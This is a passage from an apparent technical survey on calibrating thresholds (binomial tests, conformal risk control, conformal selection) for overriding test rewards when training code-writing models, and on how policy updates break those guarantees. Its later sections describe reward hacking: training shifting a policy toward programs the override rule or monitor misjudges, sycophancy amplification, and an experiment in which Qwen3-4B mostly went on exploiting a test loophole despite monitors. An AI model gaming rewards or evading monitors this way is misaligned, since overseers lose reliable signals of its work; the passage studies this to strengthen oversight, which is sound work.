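| 0.90 | 25 | 2 | 0.032 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 5 | 0.043 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 12 | 0.23 |

The first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the process overrides above 0.85. At 0.80 the observed error rate is 20%, below the 25% limit, but 60 labels are too few to rule out a true rate above the limit. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would require p-values of at most 0.0125, and none of the four would pass.

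The starting threshold needs enough overrides above it. If only eight overrides lay above 0.95, the first p-value would be 0.10 even with no mistakes, and the procedure would stop without selecting a threshold. In an image-classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted cases to prevent this.

Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing for their language-model judges, with 500 calibration cases and δ = 10%. When a cheap judge had low confidence in a comparison, they passed it to a stronger judge. The system judged 55.7% of comparisons and reached 90% agreement with people in 90.8% of splits, close to the guaranteed rate of 1 − δ = 90%. This was about twice the success rate of GPT-4 with an uncorrected threshold.

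A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of labels and test it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a Bonferroni correction over 125 combinations of thresholds. Its system accepts an answer to a mathematics problem based partly on a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. With a 15% limit and 151 calibration problems, the separate-set method certified a threshold in 12 of 20 random splits, while Bonferroni certified none.

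### When no threshold passes

The process is designed to make no overrides if no threshold passes, which leaves the specified objective in force everywhere. This can happen because the overrides are unreliable or because there are too few labels to show that they are reliable.

The second explanation accounts for Bourigault and colleagues' result with Bonferroni. Dividing 5% by 125 leaves 0.04% per test. At that level, supporting a 15% limit takes at least 49 accepted answers with no mistakes. The tool that translated problems into Lean led to a proof for only 28% of them, or about 42 of the 151 calibration problems, so the test would usually have failed even if every accepted answer had been right. A better translation tool led to certified thresholds in 17 of 20 splits. The system then accepted about 48% of problems, and 98% of accepted answers were right.

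Balaji's study measures how common empty results are when labels are scarce. It covers seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded step-by-step solutions. The main tests use grade-school math problems. Scores derived from each model's word probabilities or internal activations predicted whether its final answer was right. Each model had 67 to 158 calibration problems, and the guarantee had to hold with 90% confidence.

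With 20 candidate thresholds, certifying that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong requires at least 51 accepted solutions, all correct. Balaji set the main targets relative to each model's overall error rate. When the target was three-quarters of that rate, the standard method certified a threshold in at most 10% of calibration samples for 15 of the 21 main combinations of model and score. It accepted 5% of solutions on average.

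A fixed-sequence version raised that average to 16% and the share of samples with a certified threshold from 10% to 28%. It takes its candidate thresholds from separate training data and starts where there should be enough accepted cases to pass. Starting with the minimum number of accepted cases worked poorly because one early mistake ended the search, so Balaji used simulations to choose a starting number, usually several times the minimum.

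The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of approved thresholds that are bad. Suppose 30% of overrides above a certain threshold are wrong, and a developer tests it against a 25% limit with 11 labels, approving it only if all 11 overrides are right. The threshold passes with probability 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, which is within the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. Yet every approval of this threshold is wrong, because its true error rate is above the limit.

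Balaji calls this "validity by abstention" and shows that if a procedure certifies a threshold with probability P, the chance that a certified threshold exceeds its limit is at most δ/P. This bound guarantees nothing once P falls to δ. In one simulation with 78 calibration cases, the standard method certified a threshold in 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the limit, typically by about a tenth of the target. A developer should therefore estimate P before collecting labels, as Balaji does by simulation, and report it with the result.

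Testing new evidence scores until one passes raises the chance of accepting a score whose risk is above the limit. If a developer tests 30 scores that each have a 30% selective risk, using 11 fresh labels for each, the chance that at least one passes the test for a 25% limit is about 45%. The correction for multiple tests has to include every score tried as well as every threshold.

With that correction, the bound holds even if the score is poor, because the binomial limit depends only on how many overrides the reviewer checked and how many were wrong. In the earlier example, if the score were random, about 98% of overrides would be wrong, and no threshold would have a realistic chance of passing.

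The *AUC*, a common measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen departure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound case. Suppose that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and that 2% of rollouts are departures. With an AUC of 0.99, a threshold that meets the 25% limit can catch about 80% of departures. With an AUC of 0.76, it can catch only about one in 100,000, and more labels would not raise that share.

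In Balaji's experiments, too, the share of accepted solutions followed the score's AUC more closely than the model's accuracy. The best score came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. When the target equalled the model's overall error rate, the probe accepted about twice as many solutions as word probabilities did. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 selective methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found that none was clearly best. A developer will therefore probably have to compare candidate scores on override data.

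Gathering more evidence on uncertain cases can also help. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends these cases to a second mode of evaluation and calibrates the thresholds for both modes together. It accepted more verdicts than a system with one mode, and the observed share of accepted verdicts that were wrong stayed within the target in every configuration tested. For the median program, the second mode could be a larger test suite, run only when the first score is inconclusive.

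## Conformal risk control and conformal selection

The binomial tests need independent cases and often dozens of labelled overrides for each threshold. Conformal methods rank a new score among old ones, which requires only that the scores be exchangeable. They suit the joint error rate and the false-override rate, which have large denominators, but most of their guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets.

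### The rank of a new score

Take n calibration scores and one new score, all exchangeable and with no ties. The new score then has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding each place from highest to lowest. Now set a threshold at the k-th highest calibration score. If the new score is above it, at most k − 1 calibration scores are higher, so the new score is among the k highest of all n + 1. If the new score is below the threshold, at least k calibration scores are higher, and it is not. Therefore:

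P(new score > k-th highest calibration score) = k / (n + 1)

As before, ties can only lower this probability.

*Split conformal prediction* uses this fact to build sets of plausible labels. A developer uses one part of the data to train a score s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits case x. The developer then computes the true label's score for each of the n cases in the other part and finds the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is no higher than this value. By the rank argument, the true label's score exceeds this value with probability at most α, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

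The split is essential because a score trained on the calibration cases could fit their labels unusually well. Their scores would then tend to be lower than a new case's score, and the new score's rank would no longer be uniform.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* extends the argument to any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on a threshold. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on case i at threshold θ. The rule, as stated by Angelopoulos (2026) in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, is equivalent to:

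θ̂ = the smallest θ for which [ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the worst loss the new case could have. The expected loss on the new case at θ̂ is guaranteed to be at most α.

The proof compares θ̂ with θ\*, the smallest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The developer could compute θ\* only by knowing the new case's label.

1. θ̂ is at least as high as θ\*. At θ̂ the calibration losses plus 1 satisfy the limit, so the n + 1 real losses satisfy it too, and θ\* is the smallest threshold where they do.
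2. The new case's loss at θ̂ is no greater than its loss at θ\*. This step needs a *monotone* loss, one that never increases as the threshold rises.
3. The new case's expected loss at θ\* is at most α. This step needs exchangeability. The value of θ\* doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 cases, so the new case is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss equals the expected average of all their losses.

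For the joint error rate, the loss is 1 if the process overrides a sound case and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only remove overrides, so this loss is monotone. If the process wrongly overrides W calibration cases, the rule requires (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% limit, W can be at most 9, which puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score among the sound cases. If 26 of the 999 cases were above that threshold, 9 of those 26 overrides, or 35%, could be wrong.

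Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, prove this version directly from ranks. In their system, a language model answers a mathematics problem within a limit on output length, and the system submits the answer only if the model was confident enough in the words it produced. Submitting a wrong answer corresponds to a wrong override, and withholding an answer corresponds to abstaining. Suppose we leave out each of the n + 1 cases in turn and set the threshold from the others. At most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ of the cases would be wrong submissions when left out, because only the most confident wrong answers would pass. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it is a wrong submission is at most ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1).

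The bound is exact if the scores have no ties and there are enough potential errors to use up the allowance. With overrides there nearly always are, since most rollouts are sound. The process would therefore wrongly override almost exactly 1% of rollouts, however good its evidence score. Even a random score would satisfy the guarantee, though about 98% of its overrides would be wrong in the earlier example.

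The gap between the joint error rate and selective risk also appears in their results. On 300 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, calibration reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong submissions from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, below the limit of 6.5%. But the system submitted correct answers to only 16.7% of the problems, so about 26% of its submitted answers were wrong.

Chen and Li treat each problem and its one sampled answer as a single unit. The words within an answer depend on each other, but the guarantee still holds as long as the units are exchangeable.

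### Calibrating on sound cases only

Restricting the calibration set to sound cases bounds the false-override rate. If all the cases are exchangeable, the sound ones are exchangeable among themselves, so the rank argument applies to them alone. With n₀ sound calibration cases, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th highest of their scores, where k = ⌊α(n₀ + 1)⌋. A new sound rollout is then overridden with probability at most k/(n₀ + 1), which is no more than α. The threshold is the same for every rollout, so the developer can apply it without knowing whether a new rollout is sound. This extends Vovk's method of calibrating within categories to overrides, with "sound" as the category.

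When departures are rare, the two rules almost coincide. If 20 of the 999 calibration cases are departures, the rule based on the 979 sound cases allows eight wrong overrides at a 1% limit, and the joint rule allows nine. If 500 are departures, the first rule allows only four, while the joint rule still allows nine. The bound on the false-override rate still holds if departures become more or less common, provided the sound rollouts keep the same distribution. The joint bound may fail if departures become rarer, because more sound rollouts mean more chances for a wrong override.

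Limiting the false-override rate can limit selective risk indirectly. In the earlier example, keeping selective risk to 25% required a false-override rate of at most 0.54%. Guaranteeing that rate on average takes about 185 sound calibration cases, compared with about 550 to guarantee it with high probability. But the developer can calculate the required rate only if they know the share of departures and the miss rate.

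### Why selective risk breaks the proof

Raising the threshold can increase selective risk because it removes correct overrides as well as wrong ones. Suppose that of the five highest-scoring rollouts, the highest is sound and the other four are departures. Overriding all five gives a selective risk of 20%. Overriding only the top two gives 50%, and overriding only the top one gives 100%.

Angelopoulos writes selective risk as an average loss by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong override, 0 to a right one and α to an abstention. The expected loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. But raising the threshold past a correctly overridden case turns that override into an abstention, which increases its loss from 0 to α, so step 2 of the proof fails.

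Conformal risk control can exceed its risk limit by a wide margin when the loss is not monotone in the threshold. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a counterexample from the original conformal risk control paper in which every threshold but the last is bad. Suppose the limit on expected loss is 25% and there are 100 bad thresholds followed by a safe one where the loss is always 0. At each bad threshold, a case has a 35% chance of a loss of 1, independently of the other thresholds. With 50 calibration cases, each bad threshold has about a 3.4% chance of passing by luck. The rule takes the first threshold that passes, so it chooses a bad one about 97% of the time, and the expected loss is about 34%. With 500 cases, bad thresholds almost never pass. The calibration sample therefore has to be large relative to the number of thresholds.

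### Three repairs from 2026

Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with *stability*. Let β be a bound on how much the average loss increases when the threshold for each case is computed without that case instead of with it. If a rule that could see all n + 1 cases would keep the expected loss at or below α − β, the real rule keeps it at or below α. For selective classification he proves that:

β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

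Here K is the greatest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. With a 25% limit, 999 calibration cases and an average K of 5, β is at most 0.75%. K tends to be small if the running error rate along the ranking crosses the limit sharply, and larger if it stays close to the limit.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. He estimated β by resampling the calibration data and got 0.6%. The uncorrected rule's accuracy was slightly below 90%, and subtracting the estimated β from the limit brought it slightly above. No one has yet proved that resampling estimates β reliably.

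A small β is less reassuring for overrides because they are rare. An expected loss of at most α + β means that:

P(wrong override) ≤ α × P(override) + β

Dividing by the override rate gives:

selective risk ≤ α + β / P(override)

The published corollary states the excess as β alone, which seems to leave out this division. The omission matters little for a classifier that answers most cases. In the earlier example, however, the process overrides only 2.58% of rollouts, so a β of 0.6% would raise a 25% limit to 48%. A developer could reduce the excess by calibrating only on rollouts above the lowest threshold under consideration, so that overrides make up a large share of the cases.

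Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, change the direction of the search. Standard conformal risk control takes the loosest threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail. Their generalized rule starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until the corrected average loss first exceeds α. They prove that:

expected loss ≤ α + Kε

K has a different meaning in this bound, where it limits how fast the loss on any case changes as the threshold moves, and ε limits how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one calibration case is replaced by another.

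The theorem does not apply directly to overrides, because the loss on a case jumps at the point where the process stops overriding it, so no finite K exists. Angelopoulos suggests random smoothing for such losses. For example, the probability of an override could rise from 0 to 1 over a score range of 0.1. With a 25% limit, K would then be 7.5, and an ε of 0.001 would add 0.75 percentage points to the expected loss, before division by the override rate.

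Using Angelopoulos's loss in this search also causes a problem. Never overriding has a loss of exactly α on every case, so at the strictest threshold, adding 1 for the new case pushes the average above α. The search would then stop before allowing any overrides.

Prinster and colleagues tested their rule on answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into single claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked each claim as true or false by comparing it with a reference answer. A filter then removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the fraction of an answer's remaining claims that were false, which can rise when the filter removes a true claim. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss over 25 random splits stayed at or below the limit. The rule also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, Learn then Test and a method that makes each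 loss monotone by replacing it with its worst value at any stricter threshold. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this loss, which jumps whenever a claim drops out, so these results are experimental evidence.

The same loss would be a poor substitute for selective risk in training. For each group of eight rollouts, it would be the share of the group's overrides that were wrong, or zero if the group had none. If a tenth of the groups had overrides and every override was wrong, the average loss would be 10%, well within a 25% limit.

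Aldirawi and colleagues keep the standard rule but restrict it to a fixed list of m thresholds. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most α + D, where:

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n ln(2m)))

The bound requires cases drawn independently from one distribution and a last threshold whose expected loss is within the limit. With 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. With 200 thresholds and 10,000 cases, D rises only to 1.9 points. The authors also prove that, for this rule, an excess of order √(log m / n) is unavoidable in general.

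Here too, dividing the excess by the override rate gives the excess in selective risk. At a rate of 2.58%, that excess would be 69 percentage points with 10,000 labelled rollouts and still about 22 with 100,000.

Binomial tests are the better choice for directly limiting selective risk because their denominator contains only overrides, but they can be hard to pass. Chen and Li tested ten thresholds at 90% confidence on Omni-MATH, using 300 calibration problems. They obtained a certificate in only 3 of 72 combinations of model, output length and risk limit, all at the loosest limit of 30%.

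### Choosing overrides from a batch

Training scores many rollouts before each update, so the process can decide on a whole batch together. *Conformal selection* does this by giving each rollout a p-value:

p = (1 + number of sound calibration cases with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few sound cases look as suspicious as this rollout. By the rank argument, the probability that a new rollout is sound and has a p-value of t or less is at most t. The hypothesis that the new rollout is sound is randomly true or false, whereas in ordinary statistics the truth of a hypothesis is fixed.

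Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use such a p-value for single treatment decisions. If an intervention helps 60% of a group and harms 40% by the same amount, a rule that maximizes the average benefit would treat everyone. Their method treats a person only if the p-value for "this treatment would harm them" is at most α, which limits the joint probability of treating and harming someone. They point out that treating people at random with probability α would satisfy the same limit, so the guarantee alone doesn't make a rule useful. Their labels are harder to obtain than labels for overrides, where a reviewer can check a program directly. Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without treatment, so they calibrate on observable substitutes.

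For a batch, Jin and Candès (2023), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, combine conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses. Applied to a batch of m rollouts with a limit q, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Override the k rollouts with the smallest p-values.

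Multiplying the k-th p-value by m estimates how many sound rollouts in the batch score at least as high as the k-th rollout. Dividing that number by k estimates the share of overrides that would be wrong. The procedure makes as many overrides as it can while keeping this share within the limit.

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 1,000 rollouts in the batch, with a 25% limit. Five sound calibration cases score at least as high as the 24th-highest rollout, so that rollout's p-value is 6/1,000. The estimated number of wrong overrides among the top 24 is then about six, which just meets the 25% limit, so the procedure can override all 24. With only 99 calibration cases, no p-value could be below 1/100. The estimate would be at least ten wrong overrides, so the procedure would have to override at least 40 rollouts or none.

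As with the binomial tests, the reviewer can skip calibration cases that score below a minimum fixed in advance, because the formula counts only cases that score at least as high as the rollout in question.

Conformal selection limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of a batch's overrides that are wrong, counting a batch without overrides as zero. This rate is close to selective risk, but limiting it is a weaker guarantee because batches without overrides lower the average. If half of all batches had no overrides, the share of wrong overrides in the other half could average 50% under a 25% limit.

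Gui, Jin and Ren's *Conformal Alignment* (2024) uses the same approach to choose which outputs of a language or image-to-text model to trust. The method trains a predictor of whether an output meets a standard, such as agreement with an expert's report, then selects outputs so that the expected share of selected outputs that fall short stays within a limit. An override process would use it to select rollouts on which the tests were wrong.

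As Prinster and colleagues note, conformal selection assumes that the pool of candidates is exchangeable, an assumption that is often unnatural when a model generates the candidates. Sampling several rollouts per prompt already makes this assumption less plausible, since a single faulty test can raise all their scores together. Taking one rollout from each prompt would avoid that problem but leave most of the batch without a decision.

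### What an average guarantee leaves open

Chen and Li's experiments show how often the error rate with a single calibration set can exceed a limit that holds on average. In an early test, they scored confidence only from the probabilities of the words in the final answer. Their 8-billion-parameter model submitted wrong answers on 7.5% of problems when the limit was 6.5%, and on 11.5% when the limit was 10%. They later re-divided the problems into calibration and test sets 5,000 times, and both error rates exceeded their limits in 37.24% of the divisions.

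This is compatible with the theorem, which covers the average over divisions. The two error rates had a correlation of 0.83, so a division with a high rate of one error usually had a high rate of the other. The analysis was retrospective, reused one pool of problems and concerned a score that the researchers have since replaced. But the error rate also varied between divisions with the replacement score. With 500 calibration problems and a 6.5% limit, it averaged 6.4% over 2,000 divisions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. With 50 calibration problems, the average was 6.0% and the standard deviation was 2.6 points.

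Some of this variation comes from the test sets. If the cases are independent, Vovk's formula gives the part due to calibration alone. In the example with 999 cases and at most nine wrong overrides, the true joint error rate exceeds a value E with probability P(Binomial(999, E) ≤ 9), which is about 46% for E = 1% and 7% for E = 1.5%. With frequent recalibration on fresh cases, lucky and unlucky calibration sets would offset each other. A developer with only one calibration set would have to allow at most four wrong overrides instead of nine to have a 95% probability that the true rate is at most 1%.

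## How policy updates break exchangeability

Every guarantee so far assumes that a new rollout comes from the same source as the calibration cases. This is realistic for the first batch of a training run, because a reviewer can label a random sample of the starting policy's rollouts and use them to set the threshold. After the first update, the policy writes different programs, and those programs depend partly on earlier overrides. Training also favours programs that receive a higher reward because the override rule makes a mistake on them. Finally, if the evidence score is computed from the policy's internals, the same program can get a different score after an update. These four failures need separate treatment because fixing one can leave the others in place.

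### A new policy that depends on old cases

A policy update can invalidate a threshold just by changing the rollouts. Suppose the override rule wrongly overrides about 0.5% of sound median programs that call a library function and about 10% of those that sort the list by hand. If 5% of sound programs sort by hand, the false-override rate is about 1%. If an update raises that share to 40%, the rate rises to 4.3%, even though the rule and threshold have not changed.

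The same problem arises in robotics and control. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a conformal threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a self-driving car among pedestrians. Data on people who cross in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data on people who cross in front of an accelerating one. The car plans for how far pedestrians might stray from their predicted paths, but its plan also affects how far they stray, so exchangeability fails at every policy update.

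Training with overrides has a similar loop. The calibration cases set the threshold, the threshold determines which programs receive credit, and that credit shapes the policy that writes the next programs. A coin example shows how this differs from a plain change of source. Someone tosses a fair coin, then tosses again, switching to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time only if the first toss lands heads. Heads then tails has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, while tails then heads has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the tosses are not exchangeable. If they switched coins regardless of the first result, the tosses would also not be exchangeable, but they would be independent.

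Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, call this dependence by its established name, *feedback covariate shift*, and distinguish it from a policy change that ignores the observed data. They point out that likelihood ratios for single outputs correct for the difference between two policies but do not explicitly account for the dependence. How strong the dependence is in training probably varies. A threshold computed once from 999 cases carries little information about any one of them, but a process that uses the same labels repeatedly carries more.

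*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured both problems in robots that follow written instructions. Its system computes a disagreement score each time the robot replans, and the researchers set a threshold that 10% of scores should exceed. When they calibrated on one set of tasks and tested on another, 39% of scores exceeded it. When they calibrated and tested on the same set, 15.6% exceeded it in standard runs, and 33.3% did when a controller used the score to choose the robot's actions, which affected later scores.

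### Training toward the rule's mistakes

Many training methods push a policy toward high rewards while penalising it for moving far from an earlier policy. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise is:

expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. Its unit is the nat, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses this objective for rewards of 0 and 1. If the policy can take the form of any distribution at all, the unique optimum is:

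new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Here r is the output's reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If exp(1/β) = 10 (β is about 0.43), an output with reward 1 becomes ten times as probable relative to an output with reward 0.

The calculation that follows is not a published result. It puts invented override figures into this formula and keeps the override rule fixed.

Take downward overrides first. Suppose 2% of rollouts are wrong programs that pass the tests. The process catches most of them, amounting to 1.6% of all rollouts, and sets their reward to 0. It misses the remaining 0.4%, which keep a reward of 1. The miss rate is 0.4 / 2 = 20%. At the new optimum it is:

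(0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 1.6) = 4 / 5.6 = 71%

The policy writes relatively more of the programs that the process never recognised, though the process has become no worse at recognising any particular program.

The statistics a developer is likely to watch could look reassuring. If the other 98% of rollouts consist of 30% sound passes and 68% sound failures, the override rate falls from 1.6% to 0.4% and departures fall from 2% to 1.5% of rollouts, but missed departures rise from 0.4% to 1.1% of rollouts. This increase can't be detected from bounds on wrong overrides, because they don't limit misses.

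Upward overrides have the opposite problem, since here the mistake itself earns the reward. Rewarded shares grow tenfold before division by Z, which is 4.15 in this example:

| Type of rollout | Reward | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pass | 1 | 30% | 72.3% |
| Sound failure, left alone | 0 | 65% | 15.7% |
| Right upward override | 1 | 4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong upward override | 1 | 1% | 2.4% |

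The joint error rate rises from 1% to 2.4%, so a developer who calibrated the threshold to a 1% limit under the old policy would now exceed that limit. The false-override rate rises from 1.0% to 2.7%.

If the next round starts from the new policy and uses the same threshold, the joint error rate reaches 2.8%, and the miss rate in the downward example reaches 96%. The joint error rate cannot go much higher, because wrong overrides make up only 1/35 (2.9%) of the rewarded rollouts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a related result for GRPO with a KL penalty and 0/1 rewards: over repeated rounds, the probability of success converges to a value above its starting point. Success there means earning the reward, so with overrides it would include wrong upward overrides.

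Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition for this kind of amplification. They study why models trained on human preferences become more inclined to agree with a user's false belief. If g is 1 for outputs with a flaw and 0 for the rest, then:

flaw's new share − flaw's old share = Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

The covariance, taken under the old policy, is positive exactly when flawed outputs have a higher average value of exp(r / β) than other outputs. Wrong upward overrides have a value of 10, and the average over all rollouts is 4.15, so their share of rollouts grows by a factor of 10 / 4.15, or 2.4. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, differences in reward between agreeing and correcting were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

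Under the same condition, wrong downward overrides also become rarer, because they give sound programs a reward of 0 and the policy learns to write fewer of those programs. The joint error rate then improves even though the policy writes less good code.

Selective risk stays at 20% in the upward example because right and wrong overrides both earn a reward of 1, and outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities at the optimum. This result assumes that the policy can represent the optimal distribution, and real models usually cannot. Dymetman argues that strong pressure for reward then drives a model toward a few rewarded outputs. In one toy example, three rewarded outputs have relative shares of 20%, 44% and 36% under the old policy. When β is small, a policy that produces the third output 88% of the time scores higher on the objective than one that keeps the old proportions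 but fails slightly more often. Some developers drop the KL penalty, which makes every policy that always earns the reward equally good under the objective, including one that writes only wrongly overridden programs.

Such uneven learning can raise selective risk. Wrong overrides might share a simple pattern, such as the same misleading comment, while right ones vary as much as the faulty tests that prompt them. If training multiplied the wrong overrides by 20 and the right ones by only 5, the 1% and 4% in the example would both become 20%, and half of all overrides would be wrong.

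### Scores that come from the policy itself

Some evidence scores, such as Balaji's linear probe, use activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra computation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies, warns that such signals describe the model itself and are only indirect evidence of whether it completed the task.

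Each update during training also changes the activations. The same probe can give the same program a different score, so a threshold of 0.9 no longer selects the cases it selected at calibration. This would happen even if the policy kept writing the same programs.

Developers can avoid this drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) note in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that many earlier studies did so. The copy needs extra computation, but it gives each program a fixed score. A fixed test suite or a separate judge model has the same advantage. None of these methods prevents the policy from moving toward programs that they score incorrectly.

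### How much a shift can add to the error rate

A developer who knows how far the policy has moved can calculate a worst case. The *total-variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove that for any loss between A and B:

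|expected loss under new − expected loss under old| ≤ (B − A) × TV(new, old)

In the worst case, a policy update moves probability from the outputs with the lowest loss to those with the highest. The loss for the joint error rate is either 0 or 1, so a threshold with an expected loss of α under the old policy has an expected loss of at most α + TV under the new one, where TV is the total variation distance between the two policies. This assumes the prompt distribution doesn't change.

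The inequality also covers feedback from the calibration data into training, provided that the calibration cases are independent draws from the old policy. No matter how the data influenced training, the new policy's distance from the old one limits how much the override error can increase. The inequality doesn't cover a score that changes as the policy's activations change, because it compares the same loss under two policies, and a changed score changes the loss. Two policies that write identical programs, and so have a distance of 0, could still have different override errors if their scores differ.

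Total variation is hard to measure for language models, but training code often tracks the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, which Farinhas and colleagues mention as one way to connect the two, is:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Under Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.1 nats can therefore add as much as 0.22 to the joint error rate, raising a 1% limit to 23%. At 2 nats the added term reaches 1, so the bound is uninformative. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, an alternative for large divergences, gives 0.93 at 2 nats, which is hardly more useful. For Pinsker's inequality to add no more than one percentage point, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats.

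These figures apply to whole rollouts, and the divergence accumulates over *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. An average of 0.004 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 500-token program.

The joint error rate can rise much less than the worst-case bound allows. In the upward example, the KL divergence is 0.52 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to at most 0.51. The actual distance is 0.49, but the joint error rate rises by only 0.014 because most of the probability moves from failing programs to sound passing ones. A developer can't count on this, because the distance measures how much probability moved but not where it went.

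The problem is worse for selective risk because its denominator is small. Suppose the process overrides 2.58% of rollouts under both policies, and a quarter of those overrides are wrong under the old policy. A distance of 0.01 would allow 1% of all rollouts to change from right overrides to wrong ones, which would raise selective risk from 25% to 64%.

Farinhas and colleagues build on *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, in which Barber, Candès and colleagues developed bounds of this type for prediction sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) also gives a bound for general losses, but it adds up the distances between the new case and every calibration case. With 999 calibration cases, a distance of 0.001 for each would add almost 1 to the bound. Farinhas and colleagues take a weighted average instead, so their bound remains usable with large calibration sets. It also allows each calibration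 case to come from a different distribution. For independent cases, this approach introduces a factor of up to 2, because the proof swaps a calibration case with the new case and both positions then have the wrong distribution.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use knowledge of the system to get a more specific allowance. They assume that a small change in the car's plan can alter a pedestrian's path only by a limited amount, and widen the safety margin accordingly before each update. This assumption has no obvious equivalent for programs, where a one-character change can make a right answer wrong.

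### Evidence from training

Some methods use conformal guarantees in training and assume that exchangeability will hold. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. The reward model predicts an interval for each response's reward, and GRPO gives less weight to responses with wide intervals. The method calibrates the intervals once, before training, on a held-out fifth of the rating data. The paper's theorem gives these intervals the usual conformal guarantee if the new rollout and the calibration data are exchangeable.

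The exchangeability assumption conflicts with the method's motivation, which is that a policy in training inevitably produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Pan and colleagues test their intervals on the datasets' own test responses, where exchangeability is plausible. There, the half of predictions with the narrowest intervals was more accurate than the corresponding half from any rival method. They report no results from training a policy with the intervals and acknowledge that severe distribution shift during training may make the intervals less reliable. A response unlike any in the calibration data could get a narrow interval around a wrong reward, and GRPO would then give it nearly full weight.

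Wong and colleagues tested fixed thresholds during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on 992 programming problems. A deliberate loophole let a program collect the reward for passing the tests without solving the problem. A monitor scored every response, and training penalised responses that scored above a threshold, much as a downward override would. The monitors included a probe on the model's activations and a much larger language model acting as a judge. They set the thresholds for both before training, at a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. For comparison, they simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. They ran each setup ten times.

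Most runs with the real monitors still ended with the model exploiting the loophole. Before training, the real monitors had been at least as accurate as the simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy, yet the simulated monitors matched or beat them at both suppressing exploitation and improving the model's problem-solving ability.

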